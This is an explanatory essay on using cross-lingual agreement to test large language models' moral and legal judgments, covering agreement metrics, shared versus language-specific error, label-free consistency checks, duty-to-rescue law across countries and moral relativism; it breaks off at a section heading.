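# What agreement across languages shows about an AI system's moral and legal judgment

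## What is cross-lingual agreement, and why use it to check an AI's judgment?

Cross-lingual agreement is the degree to which an AI model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. Researchers measure it mostly in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. They can use it to test a model's moral and legal judgment, where people often have no trusted answer to compare the model's answers with.

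In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave one model the same small dilemma in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The speaker usually exercises with a trainer but has stopped because the trainer overworked herself and is taking a break, and the model had to judge whether this was a reasonable explanation. In Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish it answered yes. In Arabic it answered no, because the trainer could no longer train effectively and there was no point in continuing with her. In Hindi it gave no answer that the researchers could read as a yes or a no. Although the model answered yes in Russian, its reason was that the break might point to the trainer's inefficiency, which is closer to its reasoning in Arabic than in English.

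The test set behind this example labels the excuse valid. Even without that label, a reader with no views about trainers could see that something had gone wrong, because the same excuse cannot be both reasonable and unreasonable, at least if the question has one right answer for everybody.

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) describes wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when asked in English, but the same model took their side when asked in Chinese.

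### Questions without an answer key

A normative judgment is an answer about what is right, permissible, just or lawful. Saying that the trainer's rest excuses the client is a normative judgment, whereas saying that she is resting is a factual claim.

Scoring a model on such judgments requires reference answers, which are trusted answers from experts, courts or a human population. These exist, but they are often less authoritative than the name suggests. One of the test sets that Farid and colleagues used has 148 stories about breaking a rule, each with the share of participants who thought breaking it was appropriate. The researchers rounded that share to 0 or 1, so a story on which participants split 51 to 49 gets the same label as one on which nearly all of them agreed. Li and colleagues took 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved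 badly, and used the forum's verdicts as the human baseline. They acknowledge that the commenters selected themselves and don't represent any wider population.

In law, we often can't observe the outcome that would show whether a decision was right. If a court jails a suspect because a model predicts a new crime, nobody will learn whether the suspect would have committed it. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give this example in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, and add that people may disagree about the right legal decision, especially when fairness counts as well as accuracy.

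Their main concern, though, was with models that are better than the people grading them. Chess engines have played better than humans for years. Anyone can see which side won a game, but no human can reliably tell which of a superhuman engine's moves were mistakes. Superhuman supervision means overseeing a model on questions like this, where human overseers cannot reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one. If a model came to reason about ethics or law better than the people who check it, their disagreement with it would no longer be good evidence of an error, and they might well mark down its best answers.

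Fluri and colleagues proposed looking for answers from a model that cannot all be right. This check is label-free, meaning that it compares the model's outputs with each other and needs no reference answers. When they had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, make bail decisions, it was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes. We can see that this is a fault without knowing who deserves bail. The simplest check of this kind tests for invariance, which means that an answer stays the same when some feature of the question changes. In cross-lingual agreement, that feature is the language.

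### Why vary the language?

A tester can also check an AI's judgment by rewording the question, reordering the options or changing the names of the people in the story. Translation has the advantage of changing nearly every word at once while, if it is good, keeping the facts of the case the same. Machine translation also makes it practical to do this for thousands of questions.

Another reason to compare languages is that an AI's answers in each language may draw on a different body of writing, so asking in Hindi and again in Russian would be a little like consulting two people who have read different books. Farid and colleagues offer some support for this. They searched the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, for passages that matched the wording of its moral reasoning. Among matches with a known web address, the share in the same language as the answer was about 97% for English, 89%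 for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. But a search for matching words will naturally turn up text in the same language. It cannot show where the verdict came from, and the researchers do not treat it as evidence of cause.

Checking agreement across languages is also useful for today's models. Most of their users are not English speakers, as Li and colleagues note, while most safety testing happens in English. Two people with the same family quarrel can unknowingly receive opposite advice because they typed in different languages.

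### How the test works

The tester first translates a set of questions. Farid and colleagues compared several translation systems on a sample, had native speakers judge the results, and chose the system that best preserved the meaning. Li and colleagues used one language model to translate from English to Chinese and another to translate from Chinese to English. They then measured how similar the two versions were, had two bilingual speakers spot-check them, and repeated the experiment with Google Translate. These checks matter because a bad translation can cause a disagreement that doesn't come from the model being tested.

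The prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, must also be in the target language, or the test mixes a Hindi story with English instructions. Farid and colleagues needed 48 prompt templates for eight sets of questions in six languages. Even then, the model may reason in a different language from the question. Two of the thirteen models that Li and colleagues tested, Gemini-2.5-Flash and o4-mini, could not write their reasoning in Chinese even when explicitly told to. If a model reads a question in Chinese but reasons in English, a match with its English answer is weaker evidence than it looks. A careful test therefore records the language of the reasoning as well as the language of the question.

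The tester then collects the model's answers. A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so its answer to the same question in the same language can vary. Li and colleagues set the temperature, which controls that randomness, to zero and ran each question once. A tester can also ask each question several times in each language and take the majority answer. The repeats also provide a baseline for comparing languages. If a model's answers differ on 5% of questions repeated in the same language, a 6% difference between languages is weak evidence that language affects its judgment.

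Free text is hard to compare, so the tester reduces each answer to a verdict, typically 1 for permissible and 0 for impermissible. Testers usually have the model put the verdict in a fixed field of its output, and they discard any answer that does not fit. On the Reddit dilemmas, this left Li and colleagues with 762 to 847 usable verdicts out of 847, depending on the combination of languages. The discarded answers included refusals. If a model refuses in one language and answers plainly in another, its behaviour differs between them, but discarding the refusal removes that difference from the comparison. Reducing answers to verdicts also discards the reasons, so the Russian and English answers in the trainer example count as a perfect match.

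### Measuring agreement

This leaves a table of verdicts, such as this invented one with five questions in four languages (P means permissible, I means impermissible).

| Question | English | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Break a promise to a friend to take an injured stranger to hospital | P | P | P | P |
| 2. Read a teenager's messages in secret | P | P | I | P |
| 3. Keep the cash from a lost wallet | I | I | P | I |
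| 4. Evict a tenant who is one month behind with the rent | P | P | I | I |
| 5. Hide a known defect from the buyer of a used car | I | I | I | I |

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the verdict changes between conditions. On questions 2, 3 and 4, at least one language gives a different verdict from the others, so the flip rate is 3/5, or 60%. The rate depends heavily on how many languages the tester includes. With only English and Spanish it would be zero, and adding Hindi would make it 20%. Adding a language can raise the rate but never lower it, so flip rates over two languages and over six are not comparable.

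Mean pairwise agreement is the average agreement across all pairs of languages. In the invented table, English and Spanish match on all five questions (100%). Hindi matches each of them on four (80%), Arabic matches each of them on two (40%), and Arabic and Hindi match on three (60%). The average over the six pairs is 67%. Farid and colleagues report the share of questions on which each pair of languages disagrees. Showing each pair separately is good practice because readers can see, for example, that Arabic is the outlier in the invented table, which they couldn't tell from the 67% average.

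A model can score well on both flip rate and pairwise agreement without weighing any of the cases. If it answers "impermissible" to everything, its flip rate is zero and its pairwise agreement is 100%, however many languages are tested. Less extreme versions of this problem are common. If a model picks its verdicts independently at random in each of two languages, calling 90% of cases impermissible, the two sets of verdicts will still match about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

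Chance-corrected agreement, usually written as the Greek letter kappa, allows for this. It asks how far the observed agreement A exceeds the agreement E that one would expect by luck, as a share of the largest possible excess:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa compares two sets of verdicts, and a version by the statistician Joseph Fleiss handles any number of sets. In the invented table, 10 of the 20 verdicts are P, so two verdicts drawn at random would match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.67 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.33, compared with raw agreement of 67%. For comparison, Farid and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to compare a model's labels for reasoning steps with a human expert's, and got 0.73 for English texts and 0.68 for Hindi ones.

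For the model that always answers "impermissible", E is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Kappa is therefore undefined, as it should be, because the verdicts contain no information to compare. If the model instead answers "permissible" to a single question in one language, raw agreement is still 90%, but kappa is about −0.05.

Kappa, like any measure of agreement, cannot detect shared errors, which are mistakes a model makes in every language alike. A model that gets every question wrong in the same way in every language still has a kappa of 1, as long as its verdicts vary from question to question. Agreement measures can detect language-specific errors, which appear in some languages but not in others.

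### Where a model gets its languages

How many errors recur across languages depends a good deal on how developers train a multilingual model. They train a single network for all the languages rather than one for each. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, it learns from example answers and usually goes through preference tuning, which raises the probability of preferred answers over rejected ones. Developers use preference tuning to shape a model's opinions and manners.

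Few developers publish the language make-up of their training text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the report on a model called Soofi S, says that developers commonly disclose only a total. It also reports that 5% of the training mixture of Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, was multilingual. According to NVIDIA's own report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), pretraining used 25 trillion tokens, and the multilingual part covered nineteen languages, including Arabic and Thai. If the 5% share held throughout pretraining, each of these languages made up on average about a quarter of one percent of the total. The other 95% included a lot of computer code and mathematics, but the ordinary writing in it was overwhelmingly English.

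Other documented mixtures look similar. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), on the Ling 2.0 models from China, reports that multilingual data made up 4% of the pretraining corpus. That data covered about 30 languages, and half of it was in Romance languages. The paper's experiments suggest that lower-quality text in some languages, including Arabic and Japanese, could noticeably hurt results in English and Chinese, which would be one motive for keeping the multilingual share small. Even Soofi S, a model designed for German, had only 7.2% German in its main training phase and 15.3% in the next. The web is less lopsided. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) put English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, though it counts sites, not words.

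The explicitly moral and legal material can be narrower still. For a larger model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA added multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios, built from two English-language research collections, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry. The legal additions drew on the US Code of Federal Regulations, California's regulations, New York opinions on judicial ethics and millions of summaries of case law. They also included some Canadian case law and a dataset on nationality laws around the world, but most of the named sources are American.

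You also can't tell from a text's language where its content came from. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes about 2.83 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages, all machine-translated from English documents. NVIDIA used only a small part of this text in its own model, but it is releasing the whole corpus for others to train on. A model trained on a lot of the Hindi text would be learning from American web pages translated into Hindi.

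Post-training often favors English too. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA translated its English post-training data into French, Spanish, Italian, German and Japanese. For *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), a small conversational model, developers did the post-training only in English and then tested how well the model still handled other languages. Translation quality held up, but scores on knowledge and reasoning questions dropped slightly. *Apertus* (2025), an open model intended for a global audience, is one exception. In its instruction data, 34% of the examples are classed as multilingual and another 23% as regional, a category that includes Romansh, Swiss German and African languages.

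A model can produce moral reasoning in a language after training on very little text in it. OLMo-2 is primarily an English model with limited multilingual pretraining, yet Farid and colleagues obtained moral reasoning from it in all six languages they tested. When such a model makes a judgment in Hindi, it may draw very little on what Hindi speakers have written.

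## What follows when a model gives the same answer in every language?

A model that gives the same verdict in every language could be right in all of them or wrong in all of them. Agreement therefore doesn't rule out a mistake, although a mismatch can prove that the model has gone wrong somewhere.

### What a mismatch proves

In the general method Fluri and colleagues describe, the tester starts from a rule that if some questions stand in a relation P, their true answers must stand in a relation Q. One of their examples is a forecast for the 2026 football World Cup. Argentina could not win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so the probability of surviving must be at least as high as the probability of winning. If a model puts the chance of winning at 50% and the chance of surviving at 40%, its answers break the rule and at least one must be wrong, but the tester still can't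 tell which.

When a model answers differently in two languages, the mismatch proves an error only if the questions are translations of each other and have the same true answer. The second condition assumes that a moral question has a single right answer for speakers of every language, which many people would dispute.

P can also fail, even with careful translators. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a multilingual set of maths problems translated by humans. In one English problem, a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of the price. The German version applies the discount to every glass after the first. Four glasses therefore cost $16 in English and $14 in German, so a model that solved both problems correctly would seem to contradict itself. A similar mistranslation in a moral dilemma would be harder to catch, because there is no calculation to check.

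### Why a match proves less

Under the rule, true answers satisfy Q, but false answers can satisfy it too. For example, a forecaster who gave Argentina a 2% chance of winning and a 3% chance of surviving the group stage would have been badly wrong about Argentina without breaking the rule.

Fluri and colleagues borrow two terms from software testing. A check is sound if every violation it finds is a real error, and complete if it finds every error. They mostly chose sound checks, accepting that these would miss some errors. They warn that finding no violations does not show that there are no errors. In a risk assessment at the end of the paper, they add that passing such checks "should never be interpreted as a safety guarantee".

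Their legal experiments show that rewording only random facts can make a model look much steadier than it is. In one, a small language model read the facts of 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predicted whether there had been a violation. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo reword a single fact in each test and checked by hand that its meaning had not changed. When they picked the fact at random, the model rarely changed its verdict, and then only if its original prediction had been close to 50%. When they reworded the fact to which the model gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped, compared with 7% of its "violation" verdicts.

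The model was right on about 82% of the court's test cases. Random rewording changed few of its verdicts, so many of the wrong ones presumably stayed the same when the wording changed.

The bail experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo used the criminal records of 1,560 suspects, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected. For each suspect, the researchers made five versions with a worse record and five with a better one. The model could answer yes, no or undecided. For 78 suspects (5%), its decision moved in the wrong direction, for example from "no" to "undecided" when the record got worse. Only ten of the 78 were full reversals between yes and no.

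The check found nothing for the remaining 1,482 suspects, but that doesn't show that the model treated them justly. Fluri and colleagues think the model was fairly consistent because each case contained only a few facts, such as age, charge and number of earlier convictions, which made it easy to apply a simple rule. But a simple rule can be unjust. A model that refused bail to anyone with a previous conviction would never favour a suspect for having a worse record, so it would pass this test every time.

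### Shared and language-specific error

A little algebra shows what a comparison between languages can detect. Suppose a model scores actions from 1 (clearly impermissible) to 10 (clearly permissible). Write its score in language *l* as

s_l = t + b + e_l

where t is the right answer, b is the shared error and e_l is the language-specific error in language *l*. To compare two languages, *l* and *m*, subtract one score from the other:

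s_l − s_m = (t + b + e_l) − (t + b + e_m) = e_l − e_m

Differences between a model's answers in different languages depend only on its language-specific errors. The right answer cancels out, so the tester doesn't need to know it. Unfortunately, any error shared by all the languages also cancels out, so the comparison can't detect it.

Take an action whose right score is 6 and a model with a shared error of −3:

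| Language | Right answer (t) | Shared error (b) | Language-specific error (e) | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | −3 | +0.1 | 3.1 |
| Spanish | 6 | −3 | −0.1 | 2.9 |
| Arabic | 6 | −3 | +0.2 | 3.2 |
| Hindi | 6 | −3 | −0.2 | 2.8 |

The tester sees only the last column. The scores in it are within 0.4 points of each other, which looks like excellent agreement on a 10-point scale, but all of them are about 3 points too low.

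Could the tester get closer to 6 by averaging? The average over L languages is

t + b + (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_L) / L

If the language-specific errors are independent and tend to cancel out, the last term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and the average converges on t + b, which is 3. The expected squared error of the average is b² + σ²/L, where σ is the standard deviation of the language-specific errors, roughly their typical size. With b = −3 and σ = 0.5, the expected squared error is 9.25 for one language, 9.06 for four and 9.0025 for a hundred, so adding 99 languages barely reduces it. If b were zero, adding them would cut it from 0.25 to 0.0025. Averaging greatly reduces language-specific error, but the tester doesn't know whether the model's error is of that kind.

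Testing more languages won't settle this either. Scores of about 3 fit three explanations equally well: a right answer of 6 with a shared error of −3, a right answer of 3 with no shared error, or a right answer of 1 with a shared error of +2. Each new language adds one score and one unknown. To separate the right answer from the shared error, the tester needs some information about the right answer that doesn't come from the model.

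The same algebra shows that an answer that differs from the rest may be the correct one. If the language-specific error in Hindi were +3 instead of −0.2, the model would give the action the correct score of 6 in Hindi and about 3 in the other languages. A majority vote would then reject the Hindi score.

Making a model more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared models' predictions of real events with what happened. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 for some of the checks. The researchers then built a forecaster that adjusted its own probabilities to remove contradictions. It did better on the checks they had optimised it for, but its forecasts were no more accurate.

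When the tester reduces scores to verdicts, an error shared across languages can increase agreement. If a score of 5.5 or more counts as "permissible", the right score is 6 and language-specific errors range from −1 to +1, then with no shared error the scores run from 5 to 7, and the model may call the action permissible in some languages and impermissible in others. With a shared error of −3, the scores run from 2 to 4, so the model gives the same wrong verdict, "impermissible", in every language. Verdicts flip mainly when the underlying score is near the borderline, as in the human-rights experiment, and a large shared error can push a score well away from it.

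### Shared errors where the answers are known

Researchers can look for shared errors directly when questions have an answer key. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) did this for finance in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, using professional exam questions and calculations from financial tables. They altered each question in up to ten ways, including by translating it into Spanish, French or German, and gave the versions to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1.

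Across all the kinds of alteration, 2,014 results were wrong, and 60% of these had a consistency of at least 0.8. The translation test produced 117 of these consistent errors, and in 93 of them the model gave the same wrong answer in every version. These 93 are errors in b, as defined above, and comparing the versions could not have revealed them.

Agreement was still informative. From the counts that Zhang and colleagues report, consistent answers were wrong about 6% of the time and inconsistent ones about 34%. Discarding the inconsistent answers therefore lowered the error rate by about a third, but most of the errors remained. These results come from finance, and Spanish, French and German are all European languages with plenty of training text. A test in Hindi or Arabic might well turn up more language-specific errors, but that would not mean there were fewer errors shared across languages.

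An older model's consistent answers to hard questions were often wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. These tests repeated questions in only one language, but a model that makes the same mistake 50 times in English could easily make it in Spanish too.

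### Several copies of the morning paper

Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses this problem in section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He describes someone who is unsure whether he has remembered a train's departure time and checks by picturing the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that justification means "appealing to something independent". The man's mental image of the page cannot confirm his memory of the time unless he can test the image itself. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true.

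Asking a model the same question in a second language can expose an error specific to the first, just as a second copy of a newspaper will show that a smudge has turned a 3 into an 8. But if the reporter got the story wrong, every copy will be wrong in the same way, and a model can likewise give the same wrong answer in every language.

A multilingual model's languages fall somewhere between exact copies of one newspaper and independent newspapers. Some of the training text in each language was written by people who never read the text in the other languages, but one network produces all the answers, and some of the text in smaller languages is translated English. A closer comparison might be newspapers in several countries that share a news agency. They have their own reporters for local stories, but on many subjects they print the same agency report in translation. A reader who finds the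 same claim in all of them needs to know whether it came from the agency.

### Consistent answers that contradict each other

A related debate in the theory of knowledge is about coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes two standard objections to it. The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so it is hard to see how it could show that any of them match the world. The alternative-systems objection is that for any coherent set of beliefs, there could be another, equally coherent set that contradicts it. If coherence were enough for justification, both sets would be justified.

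Suppose one AI model always answers that people must keep their promises whatever the cost, while another answers that they should break a promise whenever this would do more good. If each applies its principle consistently in every language, both will have perfect cross-lingual agreement, yet they will give opposite answers whenever breaking a promise would do more good than keeping it. Their agreement scores therefore give us no reason to prefer either model.

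The same level of agreement is possible whether the answers are right or wrong, as the invented table of verdicts on promises, wallets and tenants shows. The table has five questions in four languages. If we change every "permissible" in it to "impermissible" and vice versa, English and Spanish still match on all five questions, average pairwise agreement is still 67%, and kappa is still 0.33. We can also reverse the verdicts on only some of the questions. If we do this in all four languages at once, the same pairs match and average agreement stays at 67%, though kappa may change because it depends on the overall share of each verdict. With five questions, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible tables, including the original. Whatever the right answers are, the English answers are all right in one of these tables and all wrong in another.

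Most coherentists reply by giving a special role to some beliefs, usually those closest to experience. According to weak foundationalism, coherence cannot justify beliefs from scratch, but it can strengthen beliefs that already have some support of their own. The philosopher C. I. Lewis compared this to witnesses in court, whose matching testimony can justify a verdict even if no single witness would be enough.

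This seems to me the right way to think about languages too, but the tester has to do more than count matches. The tester needs some reason to trust the model's answer in each language to begin with, and the answers must not all repeat one source. In ethics, it is also less clear what would take the place of experience. Cases on which nearly everyone agrees are perhaps the best candidates, though we need an AI's opinion least in those cases.

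### Label-free methods that find the wrong thing

Researchers have run into the same difficulty when trying to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method called contrast-consistent search. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and pairs it with each possible answer, yes and no. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, gives each version a probability of being true. Call these p⁺ and p⁻. The method trains the probe without any labels, by making this quantity as small as possible:

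[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes the probe for assigning 50% to everything. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has this consistency and that few other features in a language model are likely to share it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the objective perfectly. For example, suppose h is 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't, and the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term becomes [h − h]², which is zero. The minimum in the second term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. This probe gets the best possible score even though it only detects whether the number of letters is even.

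A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the objective, shows that we can make any probe give whatever answers we want without changing its score. We only have to swap its outputs on the questions where its answers differ from the ones we want, much like reversing rows in the table of verdicts.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but training might never find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested which ones it does find. They took film reviews that label-free methods could sort well into positive and negative, and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance. Many of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search instead learned to tell Banana from Shed perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again assigned at random. The methods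 then predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The researchers caution that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer that followed.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a stricter consistency test would solve the problem. Representing what different political groups and cultures believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs can be as consistent as knowledge is. Their theorems are about probes and don't apply directly to written answers, but this worry also applies to translation. A political party's programme takes the same positions in Hindi as in English, so a model that had learned it could repeat those positions in every language.

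Later work has not removed the problem. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a newer method that looks for labels that are consistent and help to predict one another. They invented a judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and gave the method pairs of poems without including this preference. The method did no better than guessing, because coherence among the model's own judgments could not reveal what this judge preferred.

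In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested several elicitation methods on public statements that fact-checkers had rated. Although the prompt asked whether each statement was factually correct, the answers from all but one group of methods matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The researchers also mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims about what ought to be done. They wanted high or low scores for the maths and middling scores for the political claims, which had no agreed answer. All the label-free methods they tested gave scores that were about as confident for the politics as for the maths.

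## Should a correct answer be the same in every language?

The formula for a model's score, s_l = t + b + e_l, has a single right answer, t, for all languages. If the right answer can differ between languages, t becomes t_l, and the difference between two scores is

s_l − s_m = (t_l − t_m) + (e_l − e_m)

The shared error still cancels out, but the right answers, t_l and t_m, may not. If they differ, a model with no errors will give different scores in the two languages, and a model that gives the same score in both must be wrong in at least one. The tester therefore has to know whether the language of a question can change its right answer before counting a match in a model's favour.

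### Wording, culture and law

Sometimes asking a question in a different language changes only the wording. For example, the correct answer to "Is it wrong to torture people for fun?" is the same in Hindi and English.

The language of a question can also be a clue to the asker's culture. Suppose a dinner guest asks whether it was rude to turn down a second helping. The answer depends on where the dinner took place, because hosts would be hurt in some places but not in others. If the guest asks in Japanese, the dinner was probably in Japan. The language can also be a clue to which country's law applies.

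The language of a question can hint at the situation it concerns, but translating the question does not change that situation. Moving a dinner from Tokyo to Madrid may change the right answer, but translating a question about a dinner in Tokyo into Spanish should not. Language can also mislead as a clue, because Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries and many Hindi speakers live in London. Whether consistency across languages is desirable also depends on the subject. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) remark in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* that it can be robustness in one domain and distortion in another.

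### The duty to rescue a stranger

The law gives the clearest examples, because we can look up the right answer for each country. In the German city of Essen, an 83-year-old man fell in a bank and lay unconscious by the cash machines. Four customers walked past him before a fifth called an ambulance, and he died in hospital a week later. Lotte Meurkens recounts the case from news reports in Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue*. A court fined three of the four between €2,400 and €3,600 for failing to help him and excused the other for medical reasons. They had told the court that they took him for a sleeping homeless man. According to a medical report, he would have died even with prompt help, so the customers had not caused his death.

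Meurkens thinks the court probably applied section 323c of the German Criminal Code, which covers accidents, common dangers and emergencies. A bystander commits an offence by failing to give necessary help that they could reasonably have given, in particular without substantial danger to themselves or breaching other important duties. The maximum penalty is a year in prison or a fine.

French law has a similar rule with a much higher maximum penalty. The Justice Ministry explained it in reply to a parliamentary question about first aid (Brugnera, 2018, *Soins en urgence à des personnes accidentées sur la voie publique*). Anyone who deliberately withholds help from a person in peril, when they could have given it or called for it without risk to themselves or others, faces up to five years in prison and a €75,000 fine. The law doesn't require the help to work. A victim who wants compensation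 must also prove that the bystander's inaction made things worse, so the Essen customers could have been convicted in France without owing the man's family anything.

Most common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, have no general duty to rescue. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a priest and a Levite walk past a wounded man before a third traveller stops to help. According to *Liability for Nonfeasance*, an Oxford comparative study, the first two would have incurred no civil liability under English law. In *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, two judges of the UK Supreme Court, Leggatt and Burrows (2024), restated the general rule that nobody has a common-law duty to protect another person from harm. Their judgment was about compensation for negligence, whereas the German and French rules are criminal, but English criminal law has no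 general duty to rescue either. American law traditionally imposed neither civil nor criminal liability on a bystander without a specific duty to act, according to *Bystander Intervention Statutes* (2000).

Some American states are exceptions. The *Rhode Island General Laws* require anyone at the scene of an emergency who knows that someone has suffered grave physical harm to give reasonable assistance if it is safe to do so. Vermont has a similar statute. In an interview with Stanford Law School, the legal scholar Zachary Kaufman listed 13 states where most witnesses have a duty to rescue or to report, though in some the duty is only to report certain crimes.

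Now suppose we ask a model whether a customer who finds the man unconscious in the bank, and could safely call an ambulance, has a legal duty to help. If the question names the place, the answers should be roughly these:

| Place named in the question | Legal duty to help? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | One year in prison or a fine |
| France | Yes | Five years in prison and €75,000 |
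| Switzerland | Yes, if his life is in immediate danger | Three years in prison or a monetary penalty |
| Rhode Island | Yes, if the customer knows he is gravely hurt | Six months in prison, $500 or both |
| England | Generally no | None |

The answer in every row should be the same whether the question is asked in German, French, English or Hindi. If a model answers in English that German law imposes a duty to rescue, but answers in Hindi that it doesn't, one of the answers is wrong.

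The Swiss row comes from article 128 of the *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937*. A model can't infer which law applies from the language, because people in Zurich and Munich both speak German but live under different rules and penalties, while people in Zurich and Geneva mostly speak different languages but live under the same code.

### When the question doesn't name a country

If the question doesn't name a country, its language is useful evidence of which country's law applies. Suppose 100 people ask in German and 100 in English whether they have a legal duty to help, and the model may only answer yes or no. Of these, 98 of the German speakers and 20 of the English speakers live in places with such a duty.

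A model that answers "no" in both languages is right for 2 of the German speakers and 80 of the English speakers, or 82 out of 200. If it answers "yes" in both, it is right for 118. If it answers "yes" in German and "no" in English, it is right for 178. The most accurate model therefore fails the cross-lingual check, while the model that always answers "no" passes it despite giving nearly all the German speakers the wrong answer. One might expect that error from a model that learned most of its law from English-language text.

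A better model would ask which country the person is in, or explain that the law varies and give the main rules. It could do this in every language, so its answers would match again. But a tester who accepts only "yes" or "no" would discard those answers as unusable, and would be left comparing models that guess. (Someone standing over the unconscious man should of course be told to call an ambulance first, in any language.)

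Testers can avoid much of this by varying the country and the language separately. The five places in the table and four languages would give 20 prompts. The answer for each place should be the same in all four languages, but in every language it should differ between Germany and England. The second comparison is needed because a model that answers "no" to every prompt would pass the first.

Whether the customers acted wrongly is a different question from whether they broke the law. Most people in England would presumably say that they should have helped, even though English law didn't require it. The judges in the *Tindall* case drew a similar distinction. Police officers had left an icy stretch of road without protecting drivers, and a driver died there soon afterwards. Leggatt and Burrows called this a serious dereliction of the officers' duty to the public, but said it did not follow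 that the officers had breached a duty of care to particular individuals. A prompt that asks only whether the customers did "something wrong" mixes the legal question, whose answer varies by country, with the moral one, whose answer may not.

### What universalists, relativists and pluralists expect

Nobody can look up the moral answer in a criminal code, and philosophers disagree about whether it varies between cultures at all.

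Moral universalists think that at least some moral standards apply to everyone. They can accept that turning down food is rude in one place and polite in another, because the same principle, such as not hurting your host, calls for different behavior in different places. But once a question includes all the relevant facts, they expect one answer. If a model's English answer to such a question is that parents may secretly read their teenager's messages, and its Arabic answer is that they may not, a universalist would conclude that one of the answers is wrong.

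A universalist need not treat agreement across languages as strong evidence that an answer is correct, though. The philosopher Michael Huemer is a moral realist: he thinks there are objective moral truths and that people can know some of them. But in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he allows that perhaps only a small minority of the moral beliefs people hold amount to knowledge. He also points out that many societies accepted slavery, often with the approval of their moral authorities. A model trained on the writings of those societies might have defended slavery in all their languages.

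Relativists think that a moral judgment is right or wrong only by the standards of some culture or group. Huemer, who disagrees, cites the anthropologist Ruth Benedict for the view that a culture's morals are simply the practices it happens to have adopted, and are objectively no better or worse than any other culture's. If relativists are right, an AI system could answer the same moral question "yes" in English and "no" in Arabic and be correct both times. If English-speaking and Arabic-speaking communities do differ on the question, matching answers might be homogenized judgment, meaning one answer given where human communities differ.

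Relativists have to say whose standards count. Imagine a question about a family in Jakarta, asked once in Indonesian and once in Swedish. If the family's standards count, the answer should be the same in both languages, just as German law applies to a bank in Essen whoever asks about it. If the asker's standards count, the answers may differ, and the language is a clue to those standards, though a poor one for a Swedish speaker who grew up in Jakarta. So a relativist can also object to a model whose moral views change with the language, if they change without the model checking whose standards apply.

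Pluralists accept a range of reasonable answers to some questions. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that genuine values such as liberty and equality can conflict, with no single correct way to rank them. A pluralist might think that parents can reasonably prioritize either a teenager's safety or the teenager's privacy. If a model gives different verdicts in two languages, that doesn't prove it made an error, as long as both verdicts are within the reasonable range. A pluralist could still object that the model presented one reasonable view to English speakers and another to Arabic speakers, as if each were the only one.

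### Pluralistic alignment

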